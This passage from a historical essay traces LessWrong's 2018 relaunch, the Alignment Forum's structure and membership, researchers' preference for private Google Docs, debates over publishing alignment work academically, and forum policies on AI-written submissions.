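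That is a good answer to the second, third and fourth reasons, and a fair one to the fifth. It doesn't really address the first, because filtering out bad essays on decision theory won't make a reader who came for self-help care about the good ones. Habryka named six authors, including Salamon and Alexander, who he thought could write on Yudkowsky's subjects in a similar spirit. Most of them were busy elsewhere, and none had shown that they could keep the whole mix of subjects together alone.

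A commenter on the plan added a ninth reason, that LessWrong had lost insightful, slightly lazy people who argued with others for fun. The commenter thought that people with political causes had driven many of them off, and that the wider culture had turned against long arguments online. Software can do something about the first problem but very little about the second.

### The move, and the traffic

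The new site's open beta ran at a temporary address from September 2017. Habryka had promised that users with at least 1,000 karma would vote on whether it should take over lesswrong.com. He said the old site would probably become an archive if they voted no, so they weren't really choosing between two working forums. The vote opened on 11 March 2018, and the new site took over the address that year, keeping the old posts and working links to them.

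Traffic is a poor guide to how inactive LessWrong had become before Salamon's post. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* reports 52.2 million page views and 19.7 million visits over nearly eight years, an average of about 18,200 views and 6,900 visits a day. That average is higher than the 15,000 daily views usually given for the site's best years, so the 15,000 figure is either a very cautious minimum or comes from a different count. Salamon's complaint was about the site's writers, but page views include everyone who arrives from a search engine to read an essay from 2009. A forum with a famous archive can keep many readers after its writers have left.

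### How much credit does the post deserve?

The evidence for the post's influence is strongest on the new site's design and on who ran it. Habryka used Salamon's reasoning to decide what to build first, Graves got his public mandate in her thread, and the project was legally based at her organisation. Arnold also took the effort's name from her title. The post may also have influenced the choice of software. Alexandros had recommended a framework called Telescope, Graves's team chose it, and the finished site ran on its successor, Vulcan. But Graves said he chose Telescope because it supported threaded comments, and he may well have found it on his own.

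The case that the post started the revival is much weaker. Graves had published a post called "LessWrong 2.0" in 2015, and a commenter was already complaining then that nobody knew who decided whether to accept a volunteer's code. People proposed further changes in 2016, and one user later counted at least ten threads about how to fix the site. Salamon suspected that she had written her essay partly because Constantin and others had started posting again. When Habryka explained his motives, he began with what he had valued on the old site, such as being able to contribute without credentials. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* credits Yudkowsky's principles and the original vision of Arbital, and doesn't mention Salamon.

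Somebody would probably have rebuilt LessWrong without Salamon's essay, though perhaps later and with less agreement about who was in charge. Earlier attempts had lacked a person with permission to replace the site and enough money to work on it full-time. Her thread helped with the permission, but the money came months later, and the burst of posting she asked for had faded long before the new site opened.

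Arbital may have delayed the relaunch. Its developers had set out to host intuitive explanations of mathematics, found this hard to expand, and switched to discussion about two weeks before Salamon's post. She was excited by the news but urged people to revive LessWrong without waiting for Arbital. Alexandros wrote more harshly that if he wanted to keep things as they were for a few more years, he would use exactly this kind of vague promise of something better.

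Habryka put off working on LessWrong for some months because he had a vague sense that Arbital would solve the same problems, although its developers had never quite promised to. The new plan didn't work out, and he later called this time wasted. Arbital had a team, working software and much the same diagnosis as Salamon, but no existing community. Years later, when Arbital's search function had broken and was hard to repair, Habryka considered moving its articles to LessWrong.

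## Did alignment research end up with one place to talk?

For a few years after 2018, the Alignment Forum came fairly close to being a shared venue for theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The LessWrong team opened the forum for a small group of researchers. Applied work mostly appeared elsewhere, and many researchers held their debates in private documents.

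### A small forum inside a large one

MIRI already had a forum, which its *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) described as a place for technical discussion of the problems on MIRI's research agenda. By 2018 the site was hard to maintain and for newcomers to join. The people running it and the LessWrong team also wanted researchers with other approaches to talk to each other, as they explained that July in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. They built a replacement on LessWrong's code.

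Habryka (2018) presented the finished site in October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. He wrote that it would replace MIRI's forum to centralise the existing discussion, and his team imported all the old posts and redirected the old links. This avoided the kind of competition that Arbital had created in 2016.

Habryka didn't mention Salamon in the launch post, and the team's beta announcement and FAQ don't credit her. But he had copied her six points into his plan for LessWrong 2.0 a year earlier, and the same small team then built the Alignment Forum. Part of her reasoning also appeared in the team's complaint about existing venues. The team said the OpenAI and DeepMind blogs weren't set up for discussion, and the sites that did host it left writers unsure what they could treat as common knowledge.

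Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply. Members can promote LessWrong posts and comments in the other direction. At launch the two sites worked roughly like this:

| | Alignment Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who can post | Members | Anyone with an account |
| Who can comment | Members, and authors of promoted posts replying on their own work | Anyone with an account |
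| What readers see | Members' posts and promoted LessWrong posts | Everything from both sites |
| Which karma readers see | Forum karma only | Combined karma, with forum karma beside it |

LessWrong readers can see from the second karma score when specialists and the wider readership disagree about a post. If a member promotes a LessWrong user's work, that user can start earning forum karma and voting with it without becoming a member.

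The forum had about 50 to 100 members, and the team intended to keep it that size. In a 2021 FAQ, the team warned that doing excellent alignment work professionally was not enough to get in. Several existing members had to be excited about an applicant's work, because any member could promote other people's posts and so acted as a curator. The team accepted that it would miss some good material so that researchers could trust what they found on the forum. From August 2021, outsiders could submit posts directly and wait a few days for a decision.

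These restrictions made it much easier for everyone to read the same things. By the FAQ's count, the forum gathered about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in its first three years, or roughly two posts a day, which a full-time researcher could keep up with. But the forum covered only part of what Salamon had wanted a shared conversation to include. The team asked 34 people invited to the beta what they wanted to read. These people rated new theoretical work 4.4 out of 5, new machine-learning work 4.2, and forecasts about advanced AI 2.2, which meant they wanted a forecasting post about once every three or four months.

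Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement. One wrote under the beta announcement that it added "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide ordinary users' "lack of worth" from them. The user was objecting partly to the Greek letter omega, which marks forum karma on LessWrong. The same user rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialised topics, but wanted a way to hide the alignment posts. Writers can't assume that someone who hides those posts has read them, so the arrangement served the specialists better than it served the broad community Salamon had addressed.

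### Shared software, separate sites

Ryan Carey, who had proposed the 200-signature pledge in Salamon's thread, had also set up the EA Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took over the forum at his request. In 2018, CEA decided to rebuild it on the code of the new LessWrong and transfer the old posts, accounts and karma. CEA wrote in *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* that it wanted members to be able to see "all the key thinking happening in EA" there.

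That is close to what Salamon wanted, but only for effective altruists and on a separate site. So software written to reunite one scattered community gave each of two overlapping communities a good site of its own, but the shared code made it easy to publish the same post on both.

Even the link between LessWrong and the EA Forum has weakened. The two sites ran identical code until recently, according to Etherington's *EA Forum Update* (2026), but LessWrong moved its version to a newer framework in 2025, and the EA Forum is now writing its own from scratch. CEA has less than one full-time engineer working on this and expects it to take another 12 to 18 months. In August 2026, a user reported that the option to crosspost to LessWrong had stopped working, apparently because the new site didn't yet handle crossposting requests.

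### Why researchers kept their comments private

In 2019, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong member, reported in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* that privately shared drafts of AI safety articles often got ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some came from people who almost never wrote on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Alignment Forum posts average four or five comments, so ten times as many would be 40 or 50 on a draft. Many of the comments on drafts raised arguments that the author left out of the final version, so people without access to the draft could not see them.

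People used Google Docs partly for convenience, since they could comment on a particular line and suggest new wording. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team thought privacy mattered too. People who represent an organisation have to weigh every public remark. Others may still find that a critic has misread a passing comment. They must then either spend an hour on a side issue or seem to be ignoring the objection, since onlookers don't know that they may have answered it ten times before.

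One author defended the private system outright, arguing that it lets authors choose the critics most likely to improve their work and keeps their embarrassing mistakes off the public record. An author who sends someone a draft also implicitly promises to take that person's criticism seriously, whereas nobody expects an author to answer every comment on a public post. This complicates the argument of Salamon, who wanted a shared venue so that people would have to answer criticism. By this account, people felt more obliged to answer it in private, even though no bystanders could hold them to it.

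The author thought small groups should refine ideas and publish the results, much as some of Salamon's commenters had suggested in 2016. Outsiders could earn an invitation by making good comments in public. Arnold doubted that people in the groups looked for such comments, and said they didn't repost their own private comments publicly.

Dai found the private system stressful because a weak comment on a draft might mean no more invitations, and so no chance to see arguments that could stay unpublished for years. Dai, a regular contributor with many contacts in the field, had got access to a couple of important drafts only by finding out about them by accident and asking. A newcomer would have had very little chance of seeing them.

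After a research retreat the same year, Dai reported that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Dai hadn't had a chance to ask them why, so *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* lists guesses, including harsh criticism, downvotes, slow replies and the fear of leaving a record of being wrong.

Several researchers then gave their own reasons. One avoided writing quick comments because mistakes in them would reflect badly on the writer, although people forgive such mistakes in conversation. Another didn't want votes to pull their research taste towards LessWrong's average, and thought the omegas and special karma encouraged people to compete for status.

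Rohin Shah, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and had written one of the forum's three introductory series, gave the most detailed answer. What put him off was that few people on the forums shared his view of the problem. He called the dominant outlook "viewpoint X" and associated it loosely with these features:

- a focus on extremely superintelligent systems
- a focus on utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is
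- a demand that every idea connect, step by step, to a full solution
- a preference for exact precision over tolerance of errors
- a security mindset, meaning the habit of looking for ways a system could fail under attack

Shah classed all of the last 20 or so Alignment Forum posts as viewpoint X, except for newsletters and a retrospective. Readers had also given fewer votes to the part of his series that stated his own position than to most of the parts leading up to it. He admitted that his definition of viewpoint X was loose, and he was judging posts by whether they agreed with him. But the researcher who worried about votes had separately gone through the list of members and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

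Shah thought a critical comment from someone who wanted exact precision probably wouldn't help him, but he would "feel obligated to reply anyway". Salamon valued this obligation, but it is a recurring burden for someone in the minority, and the easiest way to avoid it is not to post. The people who remain then agree with each other more, which increases the burden on the next dissenter.

Private discussion could also be much faster. Shah and another researcher once left a public thread for online chat and, by his estimate, reached a shared understanding about five times as quickly. He posted a summary afterward but doubted he would understand the chat itself if he reread it two months later. So outsiders may be able to use nothing more than a public summary of conversations like this. Someone suggested hiring a secretary to take notes, so that researchers could blame any nonsense on the transcription.

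### When does a split do harm?

Also in 2019, Davis Kingsley, whom Salamon had thanked in her essay, argued against leaving at all. Kingsley's *Schism Begets Schism*, which links to Salamon's essay at the top, argues that the first group to break away makes it easier for others to follow. Martin Luther never wanted a church of his own, yet North America now has more than 40 Lutheran denominations. Online, a quarrel over moderation leads to a second forum, whose new rules drive out somebody else. Kingsley thought that "if you don't like it, go make your own space" works as a dismissal because hardly anyone does it, and that the original community would collapse if everybody did.

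Commenters objected that Kingsley had shown that splits multiply, but not that they do harm. It is easier to read two forums than to belong to two churches. If many members leave, that is also some evidence that the old place could not have changed. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI, CFAR and similar organisations had specialised without becoming hostile.

Kingsley agreed about specialisation and used the word "schism" only for a new group with the same purpose and audience but different people in charge. By that definition the Alignment Forum was not a schism, since it had a narrower subject and copied everything back to LessWrong. The private documents weren't one either, but they took more discussion out of public view than many schisms would. Kingsley warned about people leaving to set up a rival, whereas the alignment researchers mostly kept their accounts and wrote somewhere else.

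### Forum posts or academic papers

By 2022, written alignment research was split by subject, with theoretical work mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or without peer review. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) counted 2,138 posts on the forum and 707 papers on arXiv. These totals exaggerate the forum's lead, since a post can take an afternoon and a paper usually takes months. In a December 2022 survey, *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, about half of respondents shared their research mainly on the forum, but only around two dozen people took part.

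In March 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, urged alignment researchers outside universities to write for academic readers. In *Publish or Perish*, he recounts that some of them told him they could just talk to each other, and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger replied that they were failing to reach strangers with useful expertise, at a time when more machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. He concluded that funders should pay only for work that academics could follow. He also suggested, in what he described as a cynical view, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone interested has to talk to them.

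Some replies to *Publish or Perish* supported him from experience. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, who had never heard of the authors and couldn't connect the arguments to enough code or mathematics to judge them. They weren't even sure enough of what the articles meant to call them wrong. Another complained that people on the forum were discussing language models in terms of complex dynamics as if nobody had tried this before.

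Others disagreed with Krueger. A researcher who had recently moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" and wanted other sciences to copy the forum instead. This researcher argued that experts mostly discuss journal articles in private, but discuss blog posts in the comments. As for protection from competition, anyone can read a forum post for free, which isn't true of many journals.

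The most careful opponent worked on alignment using ideas from neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed papers on it in two years. This researcher estimated that preparing work for conferences would cut the useful output of some projects by half or more, and argued that alignment researchers in computer science departments were already publishing for academics and would pass on the best ideas. The researcher was also confident that direct outreach had made the work known to far more neuroscientists than journals would have. A commenter who wrote for both audiences replied that this researcher was unusually proactive, and that most people on the forum would reach more outsiders by publishing.

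That commenter also called publication a public good that researchers neglect. Salamon had used the same reasoning to ask bloggers to write on LessWrong, but here it supports writing for a different audience. The disagreement was about which group of readers matters more, which this reasoning can't settle. By 2023 the case for academia was stronger than it would have been in 2016, because many more of the people who could work on alignment were in machine learning and had never read LessWrong.

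arXiv looked like an obvious compromise, but its moderators had rejected some hastily converted forum posts. Authors who rewrote their posts thoroughly did better. A LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking documents, then hit a technical problem and shelved it.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay have since begun a more ambitious attempt to fill the gap. They are the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal, which they and their colleagues described in *An Alignment Journal*. They think forums and preprint sites are fast but don't certify quality, and that attention on them follows trends. Machine-learning conferences often suit foundational work badly. The journal would pay its reviewers and publish their short guide to each accepted paper, covering who should read it and what its weaknesses are. Readers outside the field could learn things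 from such a guide that they couldn't learn from a karma score. The editors acknowledged that the project could fail and might waste researchers' time. They asked readers to discuss the announcement on LessWrong.

### AI-written submissions

In February 2025, the LessWrong team moved the articles from Arbital, a former rival, onto LessWrong. But new work remains scattered. The large AI laboratories publish much of their safety research on their own websites, and people argue about it on X and Substack as well as on the forums.

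The Alignment Forum's suggested reading also fell behind the field because its curators didn't have enough time to maintain it. Its 2021 FAQ recommends four introductory series. A newcomer who started with the first, on the theory of agents, found it confusing and only later learned how much else there was to read. Another commenter noted that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which had by then become a major part of the field. Someone from the site agreed that the list needed work and offered to use any paragraph readers sent in.

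AI-written submissions have made it harder for unknown writers to get their work considered. By March 2025 LessWrong had banned AI-written text in first-time authors' submissions. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything and spent at least one minute on every 50 words. AI agents needed a human co-author unless they had information that wasn't widely known and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

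The moderators later replaced most of these rules, on the principle that a post should be its author's own testimony. The new member who wrote *A Letter to the Editor* had read through rejected posts to learn the site's etiquette and was surprised by how many the moderators had turned down as AI-written. One person replied that the moderators' real concern was quality and that they wouldn't mind skilful use of AI. Someone else expected them to stop tolerating such use under the new policy.

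Any such rule depends on telling AI writing from human writing. In a comment on the 2025 policy, someone who seemed to be a moderator wrote that this had become much harder within a month or two and might soon be impossible. The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses while others claimed to have substantially edited text they had barely touched. In July 2026 it began labelling posts automatically with Pangram, a detection program that its moderators had found "remarkably accurate". The moderators could check the program against posts they already suspected, but would have had trouble counting the AI-written posts that both they and the program missed.

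The burden falls mostly on newcomers, who have the most to gain from a shared site. Moderators sorting through hundreds of AI-generated essays have good reason to trust writers they already know, and LessWrong's 2025 rules explicitly gave those writers more trust.

One critic of the stricter policy argued that it would also hold back alignment research done by AI systems. People using these systems would have to produce good work and then persuade others to read it despite its origin, and those best at producing it might not be well-known members. A defender told the critic to look at the list of rejected posts and decide whether allowing unmarked AI text would improve the site. The defender is probably right about most submissions. But AI systems now do a growing share of research, and a forum that relies on a human author's word will need another way to recognise good work when AI has done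 most of it.
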